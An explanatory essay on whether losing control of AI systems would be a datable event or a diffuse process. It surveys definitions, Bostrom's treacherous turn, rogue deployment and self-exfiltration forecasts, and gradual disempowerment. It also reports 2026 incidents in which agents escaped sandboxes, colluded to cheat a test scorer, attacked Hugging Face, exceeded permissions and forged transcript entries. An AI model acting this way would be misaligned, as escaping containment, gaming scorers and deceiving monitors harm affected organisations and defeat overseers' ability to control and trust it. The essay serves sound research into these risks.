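# Would losing control of AI systems be a datable event or a diffuse process?

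## What does it mean to lose control of an AI system?

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what it does. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all raised this worry in the early decades of computing (Bengio et al., *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now includes it among four systemic risks that developers must assess. Writers disagree about how likely loss of control is and what it would look like. Some describe a system escaping or seizing power within hours or days, while others describe people handing over one decision after another for years, until little remains for them to decide. Whether anyone could date the loss depends partly on which picture is right and partly on what counts as control.

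### What operators control

The systems at issue are mostly AI agents. An agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, connected to software that lets it act. It receives a task and picks an action, such as running a command or sending a message. It then receives the result and picks the next action, and continues until it finishes or someone stops it. This sequence is called a run, and the stored record of a run is called its transcript.

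The operator, meaning the person or company that puts the agent to work, chooses the conditions the agent works under but not its individual actions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, describes these conditions as the deployment context (which job, in which setting), the affordances (the agent's means of affecting the world, such as an internet connection) and the permissions (what it may do with those means). An operator can normally also watch a run, halt it and undo its changes. The model's developer can also retrain the model or withdraw it.

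A system is aligned with its developers if it robustly pursues the objectives they intend. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment is sufficient for control but not necessary. Strong enough safeguards can contain a misaligned system. So even if someone could identify the day a model acquired a bad goal, that need not be the day anyone lost control.

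### Four scales

Control is also always held by someone over something. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, and that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one.

At the lowest level that matters here, a user loses control of a single run. Stix and colleagues mention a coding agent that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. In both cases the loss was brief, and the company behind the product could still have switched off the whole product.

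Losing control of a single run is different from losing control of an AI system, because one model may be working in thousands of runs at once. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which its Claude models had reached the open internet and broken into the real infrastructure of three organisations. The earliest dated from April, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Nothing in the analysis suggests that Anthropic ever lost the ability to shut Claude down, but it failed to contain the six runs and did not discover the earliest incident for about three months.

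An organisation can lose control even when every off switch works. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes managers who know they should take a system offline but are unwilling to, because revenue or an essential service has come to depend on it. Such unwillingness gradually becomes inability, and the change is hard to date.

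Society as a whole can also lose control. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, lists gradual change, in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence, as one route to loss of control. Chin and colleagues go further and define control without reference to machines, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could lose control of their food supply, for example, through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control of anything. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) draws a comparison with the Soviet Union, whose citizens gradually ceded property and free speech to the party while the political system developed behaviour that nobody in it fully controlled. The analogy is loose, but it shows that people can lose control of something they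 built without giving it up in a single act.

### Three definitions

In a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a state in which a system has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. In their introduction, they also include losing the ability to return the system to an earlier safe state.

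People rarely lose all these abilities at once. The coding agent's user failed to prevent the deletion of the database, but someone could still constrain the damage by halting the run and, with a good backup, revert it. Under a strict reading of the definition, control is lost only when the last of these abilities is gone, which in this case depends on the state of the backups and hardly at all on the AI. When the harm is irreversible, as with a death or a leaked secret, the ability to revert it is lost as soon as it occurs, and whether control is lost then depends on whether the operator can stop further harm of the same kind.

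Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then placed each one by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way). Persistence covers the difficulty of stopping both further action by the AI system and the process it has already set off. It does not cover the difficulty of repairing the damage, which the Institute's definition includes with the word "revert".

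The result is a scale with three bands. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain; the database and the unwanted purchase both belong here. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. Stix and colleagues convert a cost of *d* dollars into a score with the formula

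100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

so that $550 trillion scores 100 and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss lies at $1.4 billion, a score of 62, which they took from a threshold that the US government has used for national-level events and adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios came out as Bounded and four as Strict. None fell below the line, and Stix and colleagues infer that a Deviation is not really loss of control as the literature uses the term.

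The bands are useful vocabulary, but the graph behind them is weaker because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for both axes, as they acknowledge. Every scenario therefore sits on the diagonal. The graph can't represent a severe event that ends quickly or a mild one that nobody can stop, and the latter is roughly what the early years of a slow loss of control would look like. Stix and colleagues also exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain.

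Defining loss of control by its persistence also makes it harder to date, because the classification of a given day can change without anyone learning anything new about that day. In one scenario that Stix and colleagues class as Bounded, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, operations at hospitals and ports slow severely, staff pull systems offline, and recovery is slow. On the first morning, nobody can tell whether the episode is a Deviation that a restart will fix, a Bounded loss, or the start of a permanent one. This becomes clear only weeks later, and the classification then applies retroactively to the first morning. Regaining control shows that recovery was possible, but failing to regain it leaves the question less settled, since people may have missed a move that would have worked.

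The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) limits loss of control to cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU Code of Practice defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It sets no condition about recovery, so an observer could apply it immediately. Read literally, it would cover the wiped database, though Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters meant to include such a small incident. In China, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) applies the term when a system fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. Those two conditions could easily be met months apart.

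The third approach comes from safety engineering. Barrett and colleagues apply STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to AI. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed this method for safety-critical industries. STAMP treats control as a feedback loop. The human operators, who are the controller, issue commands through an actuator, such as a shutdown command or a software update. The controlled process, which contains the AI, responds. A sensor, such as a monitoring log, carries information about the response back to the operators. They compare it with their mental model of how the process works and issue the next command. People have control as long as the loop keeps the process within stated safety constraints.

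Such a loop can fail at any point. The sensor may deliver late or false information. The operators may underestimate what the model can do, or trust a test that the model could pass while pursuing a different goal from the intended one. They may never send the necessary command, send a harmful one, send the right one too late or in the wrong order, or keep it in force for too long or not long enough. Barrett and colleagues expect errors in timing and duration to be particularly hard to overcome with AI, because it may act much faster than its controllers.

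Leveson's work suggests that a loss of control can begin before any accident. She found that control structures often degrade while nothing goes wrong, as staff grow complacent, their picture of the process goes out of date, and weaknesses accumulate until a trigger exposes several at once. Similar weaknesses preceded Anthropic's incidents. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet while Claude was told in its prompts that it had no connection, and there was no real-time monitoring to catch the mismatch. An engineer of Leveson's school could reasonably date the failure from the misconfiguration, before Claude had done anything. But almost every organisation has some weakness of this sort at any given time, so if each one counted as a loss of control, almost no organisation could be said to have control in the first place.

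### Kinds of date

People who disagree about when control was lost are often dating different things. Suppose a hospital group uses an agent to manage accounts on its computer network, and a written rule forbids the agent from creating administrator accounts, which have unlimited access.

| Kind of date | What it marks | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Onset date | The behaviour or trend that led to the loss begins | 2 March: after an update, the agent starts to store passwords that it comes across |
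| Crossing date | The system first passes a boundary stated in advance | 9 March: it creates an administrator account |
| Harm date | Someone or something first suffers harm | 12 March: it deletes a clinic's appointments, and patients miss treatment |
| Detection date | A responsible person or monitor first notices that something is wrong | 16 March: a technician finds the new account and suspects a human hacker |
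| Point of no return | After this, no action still open to people gives an acceptable chance of keeping or regaining control | 19 March: the agent copies itself to rented computers that nobody ever locates |
| Attribution date | Someone first traces the event to the AI system that caused it | 25 March: an investigator reads the transcripts |
| Disclosure date | The event first becomes public | 8 April: the hospital group publishes a statement |

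The detection lag, the time from onset to detection, is 14 days. For three days from 16 March, switching off the agent would still have worked, but the staff spent that time looking for a person. The point of no return depends on a judgement about what people could still have done, while the other rows in the table record things that happened.

How suddenly control is lost and how precisely the loss can be dated are separate questions. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its infrastructure. A joint disclosure with OpenAI traced the intrusion to OpenAI's models five days later, on 21 July. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Most people would call the intrusion an event, though it did not happen at a single instant. A slow process can also have a clear start,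 such as the day a government first lets software decide benefit claims. It is more useful to ask how narrow an interval the evidence supports, measured from the last time people demonstrably had control to the first time they demonstrably lacked it. If a hospital's staff shut down an AI agent in a drill on 18 March and failed to do so on 20 March, they could place the loss within two days without knowing what happened in between.

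Dating a loss of control to a narrow interval is most clearly useful to the people who have to respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes the response as detection, verification, containment and removal of the threat, then recovery, and warns that some losses may happen too fast for human decision-making. For accidental losses, it therefore recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Dates also affect who is held responsible. Bengio and colleagues note that liability for harm by agents is difficult to assign when nobody can identify when and how the failure occurred. In the hospital case, an onset on 2 March points towards whoever shipped the update, while the three days wasted after 16 March point towards the staff. The choice of date also affects what gets repaired. Leveson complains that accident investigations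 tend to lead to fixes for the triggering event but not for the organisational decay that preceded it.

Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe loss-of-control incidents may be neither detectable nor attributable afterwards, which would leave no date for either detection or attribution. For other incidents, forecasters need to agree on what counts as losing control before they can score a prediction. A 2024 prediction that people would lose control of an AI system by the end of 2026 was right under a literal reading of the EU Code because of one deleted database, but it would be right under the definition that Bengio and colleagues use only if something far worse had happened.

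## Why do some researchers expect a sudden loss of control?

In the discrete-failure account, people lose control through an identifiable act or a short episode. Its proponents disagree about what would happen. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a machine that waits and then attacks, while the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes many automated systems failing together. More recent work focuses on AI companies' own computers, where a model might escape or start running without supervision.

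### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's version comes from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines years in which self-driving vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become more intelligent. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment), and it behaves cooperatively. They let it out, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

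Loss of control would be dated to the day the AI struck. For the strike to be sudden, the AI's goals must differ from its developers' goals, and it must understand its situation well enough to see that early misbehaviour would get it shut down. It must also grow strong enough to cross some threshold. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the research site Alignment Forum, gives two: the AI becomes able to take what it wants by force, and it becomes able to resist operators who try to shut it down or change its goals. Below these thresholds, the AI does better by cooperating. A small gain in capability can therefore produce a large change in behaviour, and tests beforehand give little warning, since a friendly AI and a hostile one waiting to act would behave alike in them.

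The turn doesn't require a long deception. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI tries to make its sponsor happy by doing good work, until it becomes clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. An investigator who read its earlier transcripts would find no plot, because the AI had not yet formed one. In another example, an AI accepts its own termination and malfunctions in a way that reassures the engineers, who then place more trust in a successor with similar goals. One system would then carry out the deception and another the strike, possibly years later.

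### Many systems failing at once

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) says the picture of one malicious AI surprising its creators is probably wrong, though he finds it more plausible if AI progress is very fast. The first half of the essay describes a slow loss of human influence, while the scenario in the second half ends abruptly.

Christiano argues that machine learning could produce policies (ways of choosing what to do) that seek influence for its own sake. Training searches through a huge number of policies and keeps the ones that score well, and influence-seeking policies would score well because doing the job properly is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would find them. It might find them often, because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually,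 so it might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to improve a policy's score. Once influence-seeking systems exist, they are hard to remove, because a developer who favours systems that seem well behaved gives them a reason to seem well behaved.

In this scenario, influence-seeking AI systems make themselves useful and spread through the economy and the state. Occasionally one fails spectacularly, as when an automated company disappears with the money. If people handle these cases well as they arise, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would alarm them into a larger response. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. At that point, an influence-seeking system has more to gain from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continued cooperation. A war or a serious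 cyberattack then makes a few systems fail. Their failures worsen the shock and push other systems into conditions unlike those they were trained on, so those systems fail too.

Most people would date such a catastrophe from the initial shock, which may not be the point of no return. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come in a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, because that would be the first moment when recovery is impossible. If the war itself removes the ability to recover, the two dates nearly coincide. But society might already have lost that ability during a quiet year, in which case nothing visible would mark the point of no return.

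Stix and colleagues describe a similar condition, which they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have acquired, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capability that a catalyst would immediately cause a loss of control. The catalyst could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to carry society into this state unless governments and companies manage that pressure carefully, so the loss of control could be sudden even though the conditions for it developed gradually.

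Christiano also allows for an ending with no overt catastrophe. The leaders of a highly automated army issue an order, the army ignores it, and their attempt to respond runs into the same problem. The day they discovered their loss of control would be easy to date, but they might have lost it earlier, since the army might have ignored the same order a year before if anyone had given it.

### Escape and rogue deployment

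A rogue deployment is a run of an AI model that its developer has not authorised and does not monitor. The model could copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a machine elsewhere, or start unmonitored copies of itself inside the developer's data centre. Control would be lost when the transfer finished or the first unmonitored run began, and an intact log would record that time to the second. The loss would be sudden because switching off the original would not stop a copy in another place.

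Ajeya Cotra studies loss-of-control risks at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. She worries more about models deployed inside an AI company than about models that escape. In the interview *Ajeya Cotra*, she told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an internal model sits next to a huge pool of computing power, whereas an escaped model has to find its own. An internal model could also recruit each new model as the company finishes training it.

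Dean (2025) assigns probabilities and dates to these possibilities in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027. AI 2027 is a scenario in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Dean defines three outcomes and estimates how likely OpenBrain's best model would be to achieve each.

| Outcome | Definition | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
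|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | The AI can run unmonitored work, and people either don't know or can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion | The AI controls a whole cluster, including the power controls, so that shutting it down requires physical alterations | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration | The AI copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay | 1% | 4% | 30% |

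These percentages are the odds that an AI succeeds if it tries. They don't measure how likely it is to try, which depends on its goals.

Dean connects the odds to a capability using a measure called the hacking horizon. An AI has a hacking horizon of *T* if it can solve half of the hacking tasks that would take a top team of five people time *T*. In January 2025 Dean polled ten participants in a security workshop about an AI doing research in a data centre secure enough to withstand routine operations by leading state hackers. Their combined estimates were that the AI would need a horizon of 271 days to take over root control (unrestricted administrative power) of its own server, and 303 days to escape from the data centre. Dean rounds both to a year, or roughly 3,000 hours, and projects that OpenBrain's AI reaches this level around October 2027.

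Ten people are a small basis for a threshold, but the date depends little on exactly where the threshold is set. Dean projects that the hacking horizon will rise from 400 hours in August 2027 to 200,000 hours in December. If it grows exponentially between those months, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by about six weeks. At the growth rate Dean projects for 2025, when the horizon rises from 10 minutes to 50, the same error would move the date by about 17 months. So the apparent precision of "October 2027" comes almost entirely from the assumption that AI progress accelerates sharply in the second half of that year.

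The AI Futures Project has since revised its timetable. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, moved his median estimate for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the group shortened its forecasts slightly again and judged that AI progress was running at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the thirty months from April 2025 to October 2027 would stretch to put Dean's threshold somewhere in 2028. This date is only an extrapolation, because the revisions concern the speed of AI progress and not the odds of subversion. The group also doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic are as secure as the scenario had assumed for 2026, and a less capable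 AI might succeed against weaker defences.

### Hidden dates and late ones

A sudden loss of control can have an exact starting time and still go unnoticed. Cotra describes an investigator who pieces together small contradictions and realises that a rogue deployment began six months earlier. Since then, it has interfered with the company's monitoring and poisoned the training data of three generations of models. Cotra thinks a company could easily miss the clues, because AI agents make so many ordinary mistakes that one more odd result would not seem suspicious.

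Over six days in July and August 2026, Cotra and two other researchers, from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, investigated the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read the transcripts, and Cotra says they had no protection if it lied to them or deliberately did poor work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the same model accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The false entries the investigators found were obvious tests of the technique, and more careful ones would have been harder to find. Even when a company knows the date it lost control, the public may not. Platformer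 pointed out that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail.

The visible act may also come long after control has been lost. Eli Lifland, who wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo and others, described its plot to Daniel Filan (2026) in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the ending where the race continues, misaligned AIs build successors that share their goals. The AIs spread through the company and the government, then direct the construction of robots and factories. By 2030 they functionally control everything, although people may still formally approve decisions. They release a biological weapon only after that. Lifland says they are "not in a rush" because they first want to be almost certain of surviving without people. The AI Futures Project likewise describes everything seeming to go well until the AIs have enough hard power to disempower humanity. By Dean's threshold, dating the loss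 of control from the biological attack would be more than two years late. Lifland considers the outcome overdetermined once everyone defers to misaligned AIs that run everything, so even foiling the attack might not have saved anyone. AI 2027's two endings diverge much earlier, when a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down.

Someone who expects a sudden loss can accept all this and still argue that control is lost at a particular moment. However long the preparation takes, some act moves people from a situation they could have recovered from to one they could not.

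This reply works well for an escape, since the completed copy removes an option that people had an hour before. It is much weaker for the treacherous turn. A patient AI waits until resistance would fail, so its strike reveals that people have already lost control. The strike would be the moment people lost control only if the AI moved early, while they could still have stopped it, perhaps because its operators were about to replace it.

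### What researchers concluded from the Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident gave researchers real behaviour to compare with these scenarios. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and help each other cheat, despite working in sandboxes meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt, their most common reason for joining was to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

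Cotra published her own assessment the week the investigators' report came out. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks (cases of a model earning a good score by cheating) publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In those earlier hacks, a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. After readers asked questions, she added that she had in mind a route that goes through a takeover of the AI company itself.

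She was comparing how many agents there were, how much they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their aims were, and how much they deceived. She argued that another jump of the same size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden deployment inside an AI company, and she expected frontier agents to be capable of this within six months, by about the end of February 2027. A takeover would come later. The hidden agents would recruit newer models and weaken the company's security, gaining control as staff handed over more of the work. Once governments and armies depended on the same systems, the agents could seize hard power. In Cotra's scenario, loss of control therefore starts with a datable act, the hidden deployment, and then continues gradually.

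Some readers took the six months as a deadline for the takeover and objected that most ways of carrying one out would not exist so soon. Cotra's clarification answers that objection. The 50 per cent is harder to defend. It is a position on a scale without units, not a probability, so another expert could accept every finding in the report and place the incident only a tenth of the way along. Her prediction about hidden deployments is more definite, and much bolder than Dean's. Dean gave OpenBrain's AI a 1 per cent chance of achieving partial subversion in December 2026 and a 5 per cent chance in April 2027.

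The agents in this incident also rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, a motivation they would need for a takeover. One of the worst cases the investigators found was a misleading description attached to a malicious code change. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* recounts that a later group of agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster, but their activity set off the company's alarm on 19 July and OpenAI soon shut them down. Cotra calls the agents' lack of interest in people one of the most comforting aspects of the case. She also believes that the agents she studied lacked the permissions to launch new ones, so they never took the step that would have started a rogue deployment.

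Cotra doubts that this would hold in slightly different circumstances. The agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which describes an automatic check of transcripts, and built their plans around defeating that check. She thinks that if they had read that people would check the transcripts, they would probably have put as much effort into fooling people. This is plausible, but the investigators could not test it because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved.

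In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar considers the incident a systems problem more than an alignment problem. A good deal of evidence supports that view. Cotra cites an estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had trained the agents to persist with tasks that looked impossible. The agents communicated through a software cache that connected sandboxes meant to be separate. Engineers can repair the test and close the cache, and if those flaws were the whole cause, the incident would be little evidence of how near a takeover is. But closing the cache would not have prevented another case OpenAI reported, in which a model broke out of its containment and cheated on a biology task for which it lacked a necessary tool.

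Haldar also agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that Patel's account of the incident treats the agents too much like people, with phrases such as "giddy with excitement". The objection matters for Cotra's estimate because she counts the agents' motives as part of what made the incident severe. She was struck that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, was also alarmed by this trait. Cotra defends humanlike descriptions of the agents with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the idea that describing a system in terms of goals is justified when it helps predict what the system does. She adds that the agents' goals may still be as foreign to people as an ant's.

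In Patel's explanation, the agents cooperated because they were nearly identical copies of one model, working from similar prompts, and so tended to reach the same conclusions. This makes the episode look less like a conspiracy, but it strengthens the case for a sudden loss of control. If copies of one model run many institutions, a situation that makes one copy turn against its operators may make most of them do so at once, without any planning. This resembles Christiano's correlated failure. The correlation in July was far from complete, however, as one agent proposed an experiment that required others to take risks, then backed out when its own turn came.

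## Why do others expect a gradual loss with no single moment?

In the gradual account, people hand work and decisions to AI because it is better or cheaper, and their influence over society shrinks until they can't get it back. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They contrast it with an abrupt takeover and intend their argument to hold even if no AI system ever schemes against its operators.

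### Why institutions serve people at all

The argument starts from the claim that economies and governments broadly serve human interests. They also wage wars and pollute, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours concedes in *Gradual disempowerment*, but over the long run people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived. Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons for this. People control institutions explicitly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, so they have to keep people alive, reasonably healthy and willing to cooperate.

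This need for people is easy to overlook because nobody designed it as a safeguard. A government that ignores an election can expect strikes, unpaid taxes and perhaps soldiers who refuse orders. If AI systems do the work, generate the revenue and operate the weapons, elections still take place, but the government risks much less by ignoring the result.

In the economy, wages tie the two kinds of influence together. Most people earn the money they spend by working, so when AI does their jobs more cheaply, they also lose their influence as buyers over what companies make. Managers who let AI choose prices and investments outcompete those who choose for themselves. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI dangers, describes the end of this process, when people without viable jobs can't afford what they need to survive.

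But people also receive income from shares and from the state, which can tax AI companies. A shareholder whose AI invests well could become richer than ever. One reply is that this income depends on the state continuing to enforce property rights and pay benefits. People who can't earn wages would be like pensioners, unable to replace the income if they lost it. Another reply is that having income in your name doesn't give you control over it. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them.

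The comparison with kings supports the gradual account less than it seems to, because English monarchs lost power partly through datable events. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled in 1688. The loss of the power to block bills fits the gradual account better, since nobody in 1708 could have known that Queen Anne's refusal of assent to a bill would be the last royal veto.

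Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-generated material to change culture by affecting which ideas, stories and customs spread. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, is sceptical of much of their thesis, but in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he praises one point about culture. Until now, cultural evolution has stayed within limits that keep people economically productive, and therefore alive, because a society whose customs made its members unable to work would soon be in trouble. Once AI does the work, such customs could spread without slowing the economy, and so could the belief that people should hand over power to AI as fast as possible.

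For the state, the closest existing comparison is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' labour and taxes. Many such states give their citizens little say in government. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive at least for some decades after a state comes to depend less on its citizens. Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, though, while a fully automated state would not need its citizens even for that work.

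Losses in one of these areas can speed up losses in the others. Suppose AI companies use their profits to lobby for lighter rules on automation. More people lose their jobs and income tax revenue falls, so the government comes to depend on the AI companies for revenue and listens to them more. The companies also own the systems that produce most news and entertainment, which makes it harder for people to agree on what has gone wrong and organise against it. The same connections could protect people, since those who have votes, money and a free press can use each to defend the others. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on the harmful effects being stronger, and their main reason for thinking they are is competition.

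### When the measurements look good

The first half of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a different path to a similar outcome. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many methods of persuasion and see which ones work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the society he wants is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that powerful systems pursue measurable goals while human reasoning about what people want has less and less effect.

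A police force, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer. At first the AI does this by preventing crime, and later by hiding failures and discouraging complaints. The figures improve in both periods, so they don't show when the method changed. People will notice some of these problems and choose better measures. But as the systems become more complicated, finding better measures also becomes too difficult for human reasoning, and people have to leave it to systems that optimise measurable goals of their own.

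Christiano writes that there "may not be any discrete point where consensus recognizes" that things have gone wrong. This claim is about when people recognize the loss, so a sharp change could still happen without anyone noticing. But his description gives little reason to expect one. In it, people do get richer for a while, the forces taking control from them look much like corporate lobbying, and educated people disagree in good faith about whether things are getting better or worse.

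### A budget with no fatal decision

80,000 Hours describes how people might experience a gradual loss of control. The first companies and politicians to adopt AI succeed, and their rivals copy them. Later, a board of directors overrules its AI and sees the share price collapse, or a government discovers that its officials no longer understand a service well enough to change it.

An invented finance ministry shows what this does to dates. Each of its decisions has an exact date and a good reason.

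| Date | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January 2028 | An AI drafts spending forecasts, and officials check them | Its errors are half the size of theirs |
| 3 September 2029 | The AI approves routine payments to hospitals and schools | Payment takes a day instead of six weeks |
| 1 April 2031 | The ministry stops hiring junior analysts | The AI already does their work |
| 20 June 2032 | Ministers who override the AI must first publish a forecast of the effects | An override in March left two hospitals short of money |
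| 8 November 2033 | Banks and suppliers connect their own AI systems to the ministry's | The country can borrow more cheaply |

In May 2036 a newly elected government tries to move money from roads to care homes. The AI forecasts that the lenders' systems will raise the country's borrowing costs within hours. The last official who had drawn up a budget without AI retired in 2035, so nobody in the ministry can check the forecast, and the ministers withdraw the plan.

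None of the five decisions by itself ended the ministry's control over the budget. In September 2029 officials could have taken the payments back within a week. In 2031 the ministry still had its senior analysts. The 2032 rule was one that careful governments make anyway, and the retirement in 2035 wasn't a decision about AI. If ministers had refused any one of the five steps, the others would probably have brought them to the same position a few years later. The ministry lost the ability to reverse the decisions mostly in the time between them, as people forgot skills and left.

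The loss of control was detected when the plan failed in May 2036. The last successful override was in March 2032, so the evidence places the loss within the roughly four years between those dates. Better records might narrow this period, but they would not reveal a decisive act within it.

A sceptic could say that the ministers never lost control, since they could have ignored the forecast, and that bond markets already restrain governments in this way. If the forecast was accurate, this is a fair point, but ministers today can ask a person to check the figures. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also separates dependence on AI from permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. This country could still train new analysts. Christiano, interviewed on Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), expected that option to disappear once people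 had delegated work to something like 100 billion AI "employees". By then there would be no other workforce, and the AI systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. Whether such a process has a point of no return is a separate question from whether any one decision marks it.

### Small disruptions and a final shock

The philosopher Toby Ord holds that a true existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, must be a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative view, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that weaken society over time until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

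In her illustration, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and household devices are easy to hack. None of this is fatal, but then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable markets, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

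Kasirzadeh's account therefore includes an event that a historian could date to the hour. But society might have lost the ability to recover well before then, as in Christiano's correlated failure.

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, human influence could fall almost to nothing without any shock, while the electricity stays on and the shops stay stocked. Kasirzadeh's collapse might leave nobody in control of anything, whereas the institutions in a disempowered society would work very well, but for purposes that people no longer set. *Dimensional Characterization* combines the two accounts by defining gradual loss of control in terms of Kasirzadeh's critical event, then illustrating it with people slowly losing their jobs to AI. A forecaster using this definition might wait indefinitely for a critical event, because the slower process doesn't need one.

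Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon became global. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little support to the claim that the damage would be permanent.

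### Could people take power back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička thinks that people would notice and fight back. The Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people who depend on the AI economy and people it has displaced. Because Europe, China and the United States have different institutions, the outcome would also vary between them, which makes a single worldwide slide into disempowerment less likely.

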